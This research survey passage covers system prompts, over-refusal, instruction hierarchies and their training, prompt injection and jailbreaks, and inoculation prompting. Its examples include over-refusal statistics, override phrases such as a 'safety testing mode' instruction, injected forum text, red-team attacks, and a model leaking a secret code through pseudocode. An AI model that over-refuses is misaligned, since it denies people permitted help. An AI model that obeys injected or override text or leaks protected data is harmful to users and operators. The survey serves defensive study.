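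The style of prompt had no consistent effect. The minimal prompt noticeably increased over-refusal in the DeepSeek model, perhaps because a vague instruction to be harmless doesn't specify how cautious to be, but it did not do so in GPT-4o. On the hard harmless requests, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused least with the principles, while Gemini 2.5 Flash refused least with the rules. In all three of these commercial models, adding a system prompt increased refusals of both toxic and harmless requests.

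### Recognition or reluctance

A prompt could make a model more reluctant to answer both harmful and harmless requests without helping it tell them apart. To test this, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) examined eight chat models in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*. They used 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions written in matching forms, so that a question about constructing a false story had a counterpart about constructing a bridge. For each question they recorded the hidden state, the list of numbers a model has computed from its input just before it starts to reply. They plotted these states along the two directions in which the states varied most.

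A straight line could largely separate the harmful questions from the harmless ones even without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably widen the separation. The prompts moved both groups in similar directions, usually towards the region where the model refuses. The table shows the effect of Meta's official safety prompt for Llama 2 on five of the models. Figures are percentages of questions, with 20 responses sampled for each question.

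| Model | Harmful, answered: no prompt | Harmful, answered: with prompt | Harmless, refused: no prompt | Harmless, refused: with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat | 0 | 0 | 4 | 21 |
| CodeLlama-instruct | 4 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| Orca-2 | 54 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| OpenChat-3.5-1210 | 58 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral-instruct-v0.1 | 65 | 20 | 0 | 5 |

The prompt barely improved the first two models, which had undergone extensive safety training, and it caused false refusals. The other three improved a great deal with few drawbacks. The prompt's wording also mattered, since a shortened version left Mistral answering 55% of the harmful questions.

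Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, puts numbers on the distinction between recognition and reluctance. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones, and let z convert a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means refusals separate the two kinds of request better. A lower c means the model refuses more readily. If a prompt changes only c, H and F must rise or fall together.

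Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured both quantities in 13 models under eight kinds of system prompt, which told the model, for example, to answer directly, refuse, or ask for clarification. The kind of prompt accounted for 29% of the variation in c, once the effects of the other factors were set aside, but only 8% of the variation in d′. The choice of model accounted for 91% of the variation in d′. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusing (average c of 0.302) than when it stressed answering (0.553). At a typical d′ of 2.4, that difference would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82%, and refusals of harmless ones from 4.0% to 6.7%.

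The older results are less uniform. Calculated from Zheng and colleagues' counts, with the usual small correction for zeros, d′ falls from 4.3 to 3.4 for Llama-2-chat but rises from 2.5 to 3.7 for Orca-2. The prompt made Orca-2's refusals distinguish harmful from harmless questions better, even though the model's internal separation of the two hardly changed. One likely reason for the disagreement is that Gupta and Tanwisuth's main analysis compares prompts with one another and leaves out the no-prompt condition. Giving a lightly trained model its first safety prompt may lead it to refuse questions it already recognises as harmful, while rewording the prompt afterwards mostly moves its threshold for refusing.

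Gupta and Tanwisuth's results are also weaker evidence about the strongest models, because cost limited their tests of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 28 to 30 requests each. And their d′ counts only refusals, so a prompt that leads a model to offer a safe alternative can appear to make it less discriminating.

A similar trade-off appears outside safety. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, a 2026 paper on generating school test questions, reports that its extra prompt rules cut the number of wrongly included answers from 8 to 3 but raised omissions from 2 or 3 to 4. The paper calls the total roughly constant, but by these counts it fell from 10 or 11 to 7. A stronger model under the same rules produced acceptable questions 96.7% of the time, and no weaker model matched that rate, however many rules it had.

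Ordinary wording doesn't always bring out the best behaviour the weights allow. Zheng and colleagues replaced the words of a safety prompt with trainable vectors and kept the model's weights fixed. They trained the vectors to make the model more likely to refuse harmful questions and less likely to refuse harmless ones. When they started from Meta's prompt, this training reduced compliance with harmful requests on a separate test from 10.3% to 1.4%. The pharmacy chain could not do the same through an ordinary commercial API, which accepts only text.

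### Prompts that lower safety

A model that follows its system prompt will sometimes follow a bad one too. In *Beware of Your Po!*, a study of models that play fictional characters, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) put unsafe guidelines into the system prompt of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model's refusal rate on harmful questions fell from 91.4% to 63.3%, a roughly sixfold drop in the odds of refusing. It still refused most of the questions, so the prompt weakened the effect of its safety training but did not remove it.

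In the same comparison, a character profile in the system prompt raised the model's role-play score from 19.62 to 21.49. Zhao and colleagues do not give a refusal rate for that profile alone, so their figures show that explicit bad instructions lower safety but not whether an innocent role would. Changes to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had public consequences in 2025.

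Providers also use system prompts to correct unwanted habits left over from training. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes an automated search for such habits in Claude models. When the researchers repeated the search with Anthropic's published system prompts, they found far fewer unwanted behaviours, but some remained.

### Rules that accumulate

Operators tend to respond to each new problem by adding a rule. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, found an average of 5.1 guardrails (rules with a clear pass or fail) per prompt in system prompts collected from OpenAI's GPT Store and HuggingChat, a similar service. To see how many rules a model can handle, they added between 1 and 20 to the prompt of a text adventure game, each of the form "if this happens, output that". They then sent messages that triggered each rule in turn. A model passed only if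 it obeyed every rule in the conversation.

All five models followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates approached zero as the number of rules grew. The test had no trick questions, conflicting instructions or long documents, any of which would have made it harder.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) reports a similar test on newer models, run in July 2026. Each model was given 10 to 160 rules about length, layout, and words to include or avoid, and wrote short essays that a program then checked. The table shows the share of essays that met every rule, with 160 essays per cell.

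| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Some decline is unavoidable as rules are added. If a model obeys each rule with probability p, independently of the others, it obeys all N with probability pᴺ. Claude Sonnet 5's result at 10 rules implies a p of about 99.4%. At that rate it would have produced perfect essays 77% of the time with 40 rules and 60% of the time with 80. Its actual results were far lower, so it followed each rule less reliably as the number of rules grew. This happened even though the added rules concerned only single words and were easier, on average, than the five structural rules present in every essay.

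These figures probably overstate the danger for a pharmacy. A customer's message would rarely involve 80 rules at once, and the test counts an essay as a complete failure if it misses one required word. None of the tested rules concerned safety, either. But an operator usually cares about one rule, such as the one on overdoses, and the results suggest that unrelated instructions about tone and format can make the model follow that rule less reliably.

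Eliav also moved the same rules from the system prompt to the user's message. With 160 rules, the move raised the share that Claude Haiku obeyed by 6.6 percentage points and lowered Gemini Flash's share by 8.7 points. It made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. Formatting the rules as a bulleted list, a table or plain prose made no reliable difference across models, though Gemini Flash did much worse with tables and prose when there were 40 or more rules.

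Stating a neglected rule more explicitly can make a model refuse more safe requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested vague prompts, prompts with concrete conditions, and prompts that also gave a default for uncertain cases. Clearer prompts made models more likely to refuse without reliably improving their ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. If the pharmacy's prompt ends with an instruction to refuse whenever in doubt, the assistant may well turn away a customer who only wants to know whether to take a tablet with food.

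### Texts that compete for obedience

Other text in the input can also make a model less likely to follow the rules in its system prompt. Mu and colleagues wrote 239 test cases in which the user's message either fitted the system prompt or plainly conflicted with it. GPT-4o followed the prompt in 65.3% of them, and o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, in 83.3%. In another 504 cases, the conversation contained up to 20 examples of an unrelated task, such as translation. Nobody had told the models to drop their original role, but GPT-4o kept to its system prompt in only 54.6% of cases, against 81.5% for o3-mini. Examples spread over several turns generally distracted the models more than the same number in one message.

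Instructions within a system prompt can conflict with each other. A pharmacy might tell its assistant to be as helpful as possible and also to be cautious, without saying which matters more. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) tested five small and medium-sized models on eight pairs of opposing roles, including helpful and cautious, giving both roles equal standing in one system prompt. The models mentioned the conflict in 96% of responses when asked directly whether the roles were compatible, but in half when given an ordinary task.

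In 45% of responses to these combined roles, the model followed one role and dropped the other. Another 30% looked like compromises, but more than a third of those favoured one role. The wording that joined the roles changed how models handled the conflict much more than ordinary paraphrasing did. An operator who writes two conflicting rules may therefore never get a warning from the model, and a small edit to the prompt can change how the model handles them.

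More conflicts between instructions do not necessarily make a model's behaviour much worse. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) compared one group of conflicting instructions with three, among eight instructions in total, and found that models' choices shifted by 1 to 9 percentage points across three model families. In every family, the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no change.

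An operator can try to settle conflicts in advance by writing a ranking into the prompt. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tested system prompts with increasingly strong warnings about how far to trust tool output when it conflicted with the user's request. Average compliance rose from 63.4% with the weakest warning to 69.3% and then 76.2%, but models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 complied every time, even with the weakest warning, while GLM 5, an open-weight Chinese model, went from 61.4% to 83.4%.

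The effect of such a warning still depends on the model's weights. Developers can train a model to give the system prompt priority, which makes a short rule more effective. They can also train it to behave as though a particular prompt were present, a method called context distillation.

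## Training a model to rank its instructions

Training a model to follow instructions does not necessarily teach it whose instructions to follow. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, a paper from OpenAI, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that models often gave a developer's rules the same priority as text from users or from strangers' web pages, and that this weakness lay behind a range of failures. The paper compares this to an operating system that runs every program with full control of the machine. Privilege levels solved this problem in operating systems, and Wallace and colleagues set out to train similar levels into a language model.

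The instruction hierarchy ranks system messages first, then user messages, then the model's own earlier outputs, and tool outputs last. A lower-ranked instruction can be aligned or misaligned with those above it. If the system prompt tells the model to act as a car salesman, "speak in Spanish" is aligned and the model should comply. "You are now a gardening helper" is misaligned. A question about fluid dynamics is also misaligned because it falls outside the salesman's job, even though it doesn't contradict the system prompt. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction if it can continue without it, and otherwise refuse.

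To teach the aligned case, Wallace and colleagues took requests such as "write a 20 line poem in Spanish", split them into parts and scattered the parts over messages of different rank. They then trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request in the system message. The misaligned case used a reversal of context distillation. For a conflicting instruction v, training moves

π_θ(y | s, u, v) towards π(y | s, u)

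so that the model behaves as though v were absent.

After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo was 63% better at resisting attempts to extract its system prompt. Its resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety training) rose by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreak examples. But the model also ignored or refused some harmless requests. A model that ignored every lower-ranked instruction would handle all conflicts correctly but be nearly useless, and later work has also had to keep models from learning this shortcut.

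### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI published its first Model Spec in 2024 and has since revised its ranking of instructions. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to obey developers and users except in specific categories that call for refusal or extra caution. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, noticed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that this version also moved all the rules that had stood outside the chain of command into it, so whoever held the top level could change the rest.

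The October 2025 version splits the top level in two. OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions as follows.

| Level | Where its instructions come from | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec and its detailed policies only | Nothing in the conversation |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a system message | Root rules; OpenAI's own system messages |
| Developer | Developers, plus some defaults in the Spec | Anything above |
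| User | Users, plus some defaults in the Spec | Anything above; for the defaults, also an explicit request from the user |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec | Anything above, even by implication |
| No authority | Tool and assistant messages, quoted text | Ignored as instructions unless a higher level delegates authority |

Root and system rules are the hard rules, which developers and users cannot change. Most are prohibitions, such as those against helping to cause catastrophic or direct physical harm. The rest of the Spec is mostly defaults. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. Truthfulness is a stronger default, which OpenAI wants only an explicit instruction to override, so that a change of factual stance is visible.

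To decide what to follow, the model collects every candidate instruction and drops any that conflict with the wording or intent of a higher-level one, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that look like mistakes. In one of the Spec's examples, a developer sets up a mathematics tutor that gives only hints, and a student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The approved reply helps as far as the developer's rule allows, by offering to solve the problem together and asking the student for an equation.

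No message in a conversation carries root authority. If a system message contains an instruction to enter a "safety testing mode" and ignore all safety policies, the Spec requires the model to keep refusing what the root rules forbid. The chain of command therefore works only if the model has learned in training both the root rules and the habit of ranking everything below them.

OpenAI's models follow the Spec unevenly. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested them with 596 short conversations covering 225 of its clauses. GPT-4o complied in 72% of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader, so its lead is somewhat suspect. The test used everyday conversations without tricks, and many tested style or honesty, so the scores do not show how often a model correctly resolves conflicts between instructions.

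### The ranking as a rule about sets

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a more recent paper from OpenAI, express the ranking as a formal rule. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses. Take the roles in descending order (system, developer, user, tool), and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role i. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection is not empty

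Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

Each role's instructions narrow the set of possible responses unless they contradict instructions from the roles above, in which case they have no effect. The rule therefore always leaves at least one possible response.

The pharmacy's system prompt forbids approving any dose above the label, so B₁ contains every reply that doesn't approve one. The customer asks for an answer in Spanish, and some replies in B₁ are in Spanish, so B₂ contains just those. A retrieved forum page contains an instruction to say that 8 grams a day is safe. No reply in B₂ says this, so B₃ equals B₂, and the customer gets a Spanish answer that keeps to the label.

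Read literally, the rule goes wrong when one message contains two instructions. If the customer writes "answer in Spanish and tell me four more are fine", C₂ contains only Spanish replies that approve the overdose. C₂ and B₁ have no replies in common, so the rule discards all of C₂, including the harmless request for Spanish. The Model Spec avoids this by having the model judge each instruction separately.

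Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, make the separate treatment precise. They split the messages into single instructions and use a language model to find pairs that contradict each other. A solver then chooses which instructions to keep by maximising

∑ⱼ wⱼzⱼ, with wⱼ = M^(K − aⱼ)

where zⱼ is 1 if it keeps instruction j and 0 if not, K is the depth of the hierarchy, and aⱼ is 0 for system instructions, 1 for user instructions and 2 for text from tools, documents or earlier conversation. It may not keep both members of a contradictory pair. If M is larger than the number of instructions, one system instruction outweighs everything below it. The request for Spanish now survives and only the request for approval goes. Checking pairs can still miss a conflict among three instructions. A ten-word limit is compatible with either of two compulsory six-word sentences,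 but not with both.

Deciding what a message asks for can be harder than ranking it. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, give the example of an assistant that must not share project details outside the company. An outsider emails to ask when the next model will be released. If the user wants a summary of the inbox, the assistant can simply report the question, but if the user wants it to answer new emails, the question becomes a request to break the rule. The set notation applies only after a person or model has decided what the message asks for.

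### Training on rules a program can check

Using reinforcement learning to teach a model this ranking requires a reliable way to score responses, and judge models are not reliable enough. In one example from IH-Challenge, the system message allowed only the answers "positive", "negative" and "neutral", but a lower-ranked message required a capital letter. The model correctly answered "positive", but the judge model wrongly scored the exchange as a win for the attacker.

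The OpenAI team therefore chose rules that a short Python program can check, such as answering in valid JSON, including the word "kiwi" or never revealing a PIN. Some tasks combine two to six of these rules, and others require the model to extract something from a message and report it in a strict format. The tasks are deliberately easy, so a failure usually means the model followed the wrong instruction rather than lacked the ability. Each task consists of a high-ranked instruction, a checking program and a blank for a lower-ranked message. The program checks only the high-ranked instruction, so it stays valid whatever message fills the blank.

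During training, a second model without safety training, the attacker, writes the conflicting message. It proposes a text, finds out whether the model in training followed its rule, and revises the text until the attacker stops or runs out of attempts. The model in training then answers the final version several times, and reinforcement learning favours the answers that pass. The attacker's weights never change, but its messages become harder to resist because it tests them against a model that keeps improving.

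A program that checks only the higher rule can accept wrong refusals. Suppose the system message contains a secret PIN, and the user asks for a made-up PIN to test some software. The model can grant this request without revealing the secret, so the correct replies lie in B₁ ∩ C₂. A refusal lies in B₁ but not in C₂, so it is wrong, but a program that looks only for the secret PIN would pass it. The team therefore added harmless requests reworded to look forbidden, and counted refusing them as a failure.

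After GPT-5-Mini was trained this way, its average robustness, the share of conflicts in which it followed the higher-ranked instruction, rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. The table shows some of the individual results on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| System against user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Developer against user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System against developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
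| Prompt injection, OpenAI's internal test | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Prompt injection, CyberSecEval 2 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Chat win rate against OpenAI's o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Score for users' preferences | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Some of the 16 tests closely resemble the training tasks, so the results on other material are more informative. Robustness rose from 0.82 to 0.89 on conflicts that Mu and colleagues wrote by hand, and from 0.88 to 0.95 on their conversations full of distracting examples. The perfect score on prompt injection, where text from a tool contains hidden instructions, is less impressive than it looks, because that test used a fixed set of attacks and the gain on the public test was only three points.

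The model got no better at handling conflicts between system and developer instructions, which matters because a provider relies on that ranking to restrain the businesses that build on its model. Its chat win rate and preference score fell, which suggests a small loss in ordinary helpfulness, while its science and mathematics scores held steady.

The most important result on how the layers combine came from tests on difficult conversations about safety. When the system prompt contained a safety policy, the trained model's rate of unsafe behaviour was 0.7%, compared with 6.6% for GPT-5-Mini, with helpfulness largely preserved. The training had excluded jailbreaks because no simple program can score them. It seems to have made the model give more weight to the system prompt, which supplied the policy.

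### The price of leaving out harmless requests

Guo and colleagues repeated the training with some kinds of task removed. Higher is better in every column, including the one for over-refusal.

| Training tasks | Robustness | Avoiding over-refusal | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.957 | 0.773 |
| Without the over-refusal tasks | 0.957 | 0.831 | 0.974 | 0.613 |
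| Without the over-refusal and single-rule tasks | 0.924 | 0.899 | 0.957 | 0.751 |

Leaving out the over-refusal tasks raised the model's robustness and safety scores by less than two points each but lowered its helpfulness score by 16 points. A developer who looked only at the robustness and safety columns would have chosen the worse model. Removing the single-rule tasks as well restored most of the helpfulness (last row), which suggests that training on those tasks caused the drop. Many of them concern passwords and PINs, which a model can protect simply by refusing.

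In a harder test, the team recruited 127 remote workers to try to make the original and trained models break the rules. Those who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type. The workers could revise their attacks as often as they liked. They succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made an average of 33 attempts per task on the original and 52 on the trained model.

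Adding a monitor, which was the same model checking each reply for violations, lowered the figure to 7.1%. With about 265 tasks per system, this drop is less than two standard errors, so the monitor's benefit is likely but not certain. The test also counted every flagged reply as a failed attack, so it does not show how many good replies a monitor would block.

The team also tried safeguards that need no training, such as stating the ranking in the system prompt or repeating the higher-ranked instruction after the lower one. Repeating the instruction made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. Such additions gave the trained model a smaller gain in robustness and a larger loss in capability, and some made it worse on both measures. Operators who move to a better-trained model therefore have reason to test whether their old reminders still help.

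### Where reasoning models still fail

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, researchers may be able to see where it failed to rank its instructions correctly. Kariyappa and Suh distinguish three kinds of failure: the model may overlook the higher-priority instruction, notice it but give priority to the wrong one, or reach the right decision and then write a reply that violates it. They tested three reasoning models on conflicts between a system message and a later user message, with zero, four or eight harmless exchanges in between.

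Longer conversations generally led to more violations, and often to different kinds. When nothing separated the conflicting instructions, Qwen3.6-35B mostly failed on formatting and wording rules by prioritizing the wrong instruction. As the conversation grew, it increasingly overlooked the system's rule. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on safety conflicts, it had usually reasoned correctly and then broken the rule anyway. In one such failure, a model noted that its reply must not contain a secret code, then translated its system instructions into pseudocode that included the secret code. Another model sorted the failures by reading the written reasoning, which may not fully reflect what the tested model computed.

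Detecting a conflict between instructions was much easier than following the higher-priority one. In one test, Gemma-4-31B had instructions to answer only in English, and the user asked for French. The model kept to English in 61.7% of cases when one exchange separated the instructions from the request, and in none when eight did. When asked directly whether the request conflicted with a higher instruction, it was almost always right, even in the longest conversations.

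Kariyappa and Suh used this ability to build two checks. The first runs alongside the main reply and restarts it with a warning if the input contains a conflict. The second reads the finished draft and has the model rewrite it if it breaks a rule. The first check added 17% to the median response time, and the second added 48%. Checking the draft reduced violations of formatting and wording rules by 81–99% across three models, including 86% for GPT-5.3.

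Attacks that adapted to the model's replies were harder to stop. The input check cut their success against GPT-5.3 by 45%, and the draft check cut it by 30%. The input check had detected nearly all of the attacks that still succeeded, so the model complied with them despite an explicit warning. A general reminder of the ranking helped Gemma, hardly affected GPT-5.3 and made Claude Sonnet 4.6 worse, which fits OpenAI's finding that reminders cannot replace training.

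### Five levels instead of three

Real products often need more levels than Wallace and colleagues used. In *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Bolliger and Jäger (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on five: platform policy, developer prompt, settings for the individual user, user message, and tool output. Five levels produce ten pairs that can conflict. Bolliger and Jäger marked each level with special tokens and added to every token a learned vector identifying its level, which gives the model something closer to a separate channel for each source.

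They also changed DPO so that some violations count for more. For a conflict in which level i should prevail over a lower level j, the loss is

−log σ(β·Δ − δ), with δ = 0.3·(j − i)·(4 − i)

Levels run from 0 for platform policy to 4 for tool output, and σ is the logistic function. Δ measures how far training has shifted the model's log-odds towards the correct response over the incorrect one, and a larger δ requires a larger shift. δ is 4.8 when a tool output conflicts with platform policy and 0.3 when it conflicts with the user. A simpler version used only the distance between levels i and j, with δ = 0.3·(j − i).

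| Model | Conflicts resolved correctly | Same conflicts as plain text | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with level markers | 24.5% | 66.0% | 4.4% |
| Standard DPO | 81.4% | 79.0% | 12.0% |
| Weighted by distance and rank | 83.8% | 79.3% | 5.7% |
| Weighted by distance only | 71.9% | 84.3% | 2.4% |
| Distance only, no level vectors | 67.7% | 81.0% | 57.6% |
| Distance only, trained on three levels | 77.8% | 78.0% | 7.4% |

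The rise from 24.5% to 83.8% overstates how much the model improved at ranking instructions. The original model had never seen the level markers and gave a non-empty answer to only 49% of the conflicts. It already scored 66.0% on the same conflicts in plain text, so the improvement in ranking is probably closer to 13 to 18 points. The lead over standard DPO is small, and each method was trained only once. Over-refusal fell by half, which is a clearer benefit.

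Without the level vectors, the model refused more than half of all harmless prompts, apparently because it could detect that a prompt had several parts but not how they ranked. The three-level version did well overall, but it correctly resolved only 51.1% of conflicts between the developer's prompt and the individual user's settings, because its training had merged those two levels and so hadn't taught it which should take priority.

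### Changing the balance inside the model

Researchers can also correct the ranking while a model is running. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, work on attention heads, the parts of a model that gather information from earlier tokens. Each head computes a weighted sum

o = ∑ₜ aₜvₜ

where vₜ is the information from token t and aₜ is the weight the head gives it. Their method finds the heads in which the user's conflicting instruction contributes more to the next token than the system's does. In those heads it multiplies vₜ by 3.5 for the system's instruction and by 0.25 for the user's.

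In one set of conflicts between system and user instructions, Llama-3.1-70B initially followed the system instruction in 4.9% of cases. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the prompt raised this to 31.7%, while the adjustment raised it to 92.0%. Nearly the same attention heads still favoured the user's instruction after the sentence was added, which helps explain why emphasis worked much less well than the adjustment.

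A simpler version of the adjustment, which boosts the whole system message and suppresses the whole user message, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score from 66.1 to 57.6 because it also suppresses the question the model has to answer. With milder suppression, the score was 64.2, and the model still followed the system message's instruction in 60.6% of conflicts, up from 6.8%. Like Zheng and colleagues' trainable prompt vectors, the method does not work through an ordinary commercial API.

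### Who prevails and who is right

All of these methods help a model obey the right party, but none helps it judge whether that party's instruction is a good one. If the pharmacy chain tells its assistant not to mention a known fault in a product it sells, a model that ranks instructions perfectly will keep quiet unless a higher-ranked rule forbids silence. The robustness tests would count this as a success, because they measure only whether the model followed the higher-ranked instruction. Bolliger and Jäger acknowledge the danger that companies could use the same training to put commercial priorities above users' well-being.

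OpenAI argues that if its models chose which instructions to obey according to a view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It prefers a short list of hard rules and wide freedom within them, even though some people will dislike the result in particular cases. This approach also makes models more predictable. Anyone who could invent a good moral reason could manipulate a model that set instructions aside whenever it found one. Under the Spec, models should not let such arguments from lower-ranked messages change how they apply higher-ranked rules.

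The answer depends on the hard rules, which leave gaps. In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI promises users of its own products easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. It encourages businesses that build on its models to do the same but does not require it. It trusts that businesses that restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. Competition does little to help a customer who may already have taken too much paracetamol, although the root rule against direct physical harm probably covers that customer. The rule is much less likely to apply if the assistant steers a customer towards a more expensive brand of the same drug.

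Training a model to rank its instructions better therefore makes the content of the highest-ranked instructions matter more. The training that cut unsafe behaviour to 0.7% under a careful safety policy would presumably also make a model follow a careless or self-serving policy more closely, except where a hard rule in its weights stops it.

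## How the prompt used during fine-tuning limits what is learned

Fine-tuning raises the probability of a response given all the text before it, including the system prompt. If every training example starts with the same system prompt s, the loss contains only terms of the form log π_θ(yₜ | s, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), so it doesn't measure how the model behaves under a different prompt. Most of what the model learns still affects its behaviour under other prompts, because it uses the same weights for all of them. The size of this effect depends partly on what s contains, which the developer can choose.

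Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, give a rough formula for this. Let T(c) be how strongly a model shows some trait under prompt c before fine-tuning, T′(c) the same after fine-tuning, and T* the level of the trait in the training data. If training under s brings the model to T* under that prompt, then under another prompt c

T′(c) − T(c) = k·(T* − T(s))

where k is the share of the change that carries over from s to c. A developer who wants to keep a trait from spreading can therefore choose an s from which little carries over, which makes k small. Or the developer can choose an s under which the model already shows the trait, which leaves little to learn.

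### Leaving the safety prompt out of training

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, found that it can be a serious mistake to fine-tune a model with the same safety prompt it will have in deployment. Developers would naturally do this so that training resembles use. The researchers fine-tuned the 7B version of Llama 2-Chat on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, using several prompt templates, and then ran each tuned model with every template. To measure safety, they wrote DirectHarm4, a set of 400 plainly worded harmful requests in four categories where tuned models tend to do badly. GPT-4 rated the harm in each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as unsafe.

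The table compares a plain chat template, which only marks where the user's message begins and ends, with the same template plus Meta's safety prompt.

| Prompt in training | Prompt in use | Unsafe-response rate | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No maths training | Plain | 2.75% | 20.3% |
| No maths training | Safety | 0.00% | 6.5% |
| Plain | Plain | 11.00% | 33.4% |
| Safety | Safety | 18.08% | 33.5% |
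| Safety | Plain | 6.83% | 31.6% |
| Plain | Safety | 1.08% | 30.0% |

The model was less safe with the safety prompt in both training and use than with no safety prompt. Leaving the prompt out of training and adding it afterwards kept the unsafe-response rate close to zero but lowered maths accuracy by 3.5 points. Stopping training earlier gave a worse balance between safety and accuracy.

The likely reason is that a safety prompt works through its learned association with refusals, as explained earlier using Bayes' rule. When the prompt is included in maths training, it precedes thousands of direct answers and no refusals, which weakens the association. Llama even became safer when the prompt it had trained with was removed (6.83% without it, 18.08% with it), as though the prompt had become a cue for the habits learned from the maths data. Training on the plain template also makes the model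 more compliant, but it leaves the safety prompt's association with refusal mostly intact.

This explanation fits the numbers, but Lyu and colleagues did not test it, and they write that the mechanism is not yet well understood. Some of their other results complicate it. GPT-3.5 Turbo, trained on the same problems with the safety prompt, was less safe without the prompt (36.25%) than with it (27.00%), so the prompt still helped somewhat. Safety also fell noticeably when they trained with Meta's safety prompt and deployed with a different safety prompt, so changing the wording between training and use is not enough. Preserving safety seems to depend on keeping safety prompts in general out of the training data.

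The recommended combination also worked on other models and data. It lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's unsafe-response rate to 4.50%, with maths accuracy of 72.4% against 73.1%. Llama trained on OpenOrca, a broad set of instructions, had a rate of 2.50% instead of 21.50% and answered more science questions correctly, though this was a single run. With ChatDoctor, a collection of medical conversations and the dataset closest to the pharmacy's needs, the rate was 1.50% instead of 3.75%. The difference was small because medical training had done little damage to begin with.

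Adding safety examples to the training data reduces the need to keep the safety prompt out of training but does not remove it. When Lyu and colleagues mixed in 2,483 harmful requests with safe replies, the rate of unsafe responses to DirectHarm4 fell to 2.50%, even with the safety prompt in both training and use. They then wrote 100 requests that begin like a maths problem and end by asking for something harmful, unlike any of the safety examples. With the safety examples included in training, the model that had the safety prompt throughout gave unsafe responses to 12% of these requests, compared with 4% for the model given the prompt only after training. The latter model's rate was 5% without the safety examples.

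Wichers and colleagues later used the method as a baseline on several small open models, with much weaker results. Their training data contained examples of the unwanted behaviour, such as responses that praised every user's answer as correct. They tried seven prompts warning the trained model that the user might be wrong, but even the best reduced its false agreement only slightly. Adding a good prompt after training seems to protect habits that the training data didn't address, but to do much less to suppress a habit the model learned from that data.

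### Asking for the unwanted trait

When training data teaches a bad habit, one remedy is to request the habit in the training prompt and drop the request after training. Two groups independently developed this method, called inoculation prompting. Unlike context distillation, it is meant to make the prompt's effect disappear when the prompt is removed.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated it with two harmless traits in *Inoculation Prompting*, which has the same main title as Wichers and colleagues' paper. They rewrote the answers to GSM8K problems in Spanish and in capital letters, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. The model learned both traits and showed them on unrelated questions too. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it for testing, the model answered in English, often in capitals, although none of the training answers were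 in English. When they used a prompt about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with ordinary lower-case text.

Inoculating a model against one trait sometimes also weakened its learning of another. GPT-4.1 learned the capitals less well when it was inoculated against Spanish, though the smaller Qwen2.5-7B did not. Wichers and colleagues saw a more severe case when they trained GPT-4.1 mini on responses that were both empathetic and playful. A prompt asking for playfulness kept the model from learning playfulness, but it also kept the model from learning empathy, because a model asked to be playful tends to sound empathetic as well.

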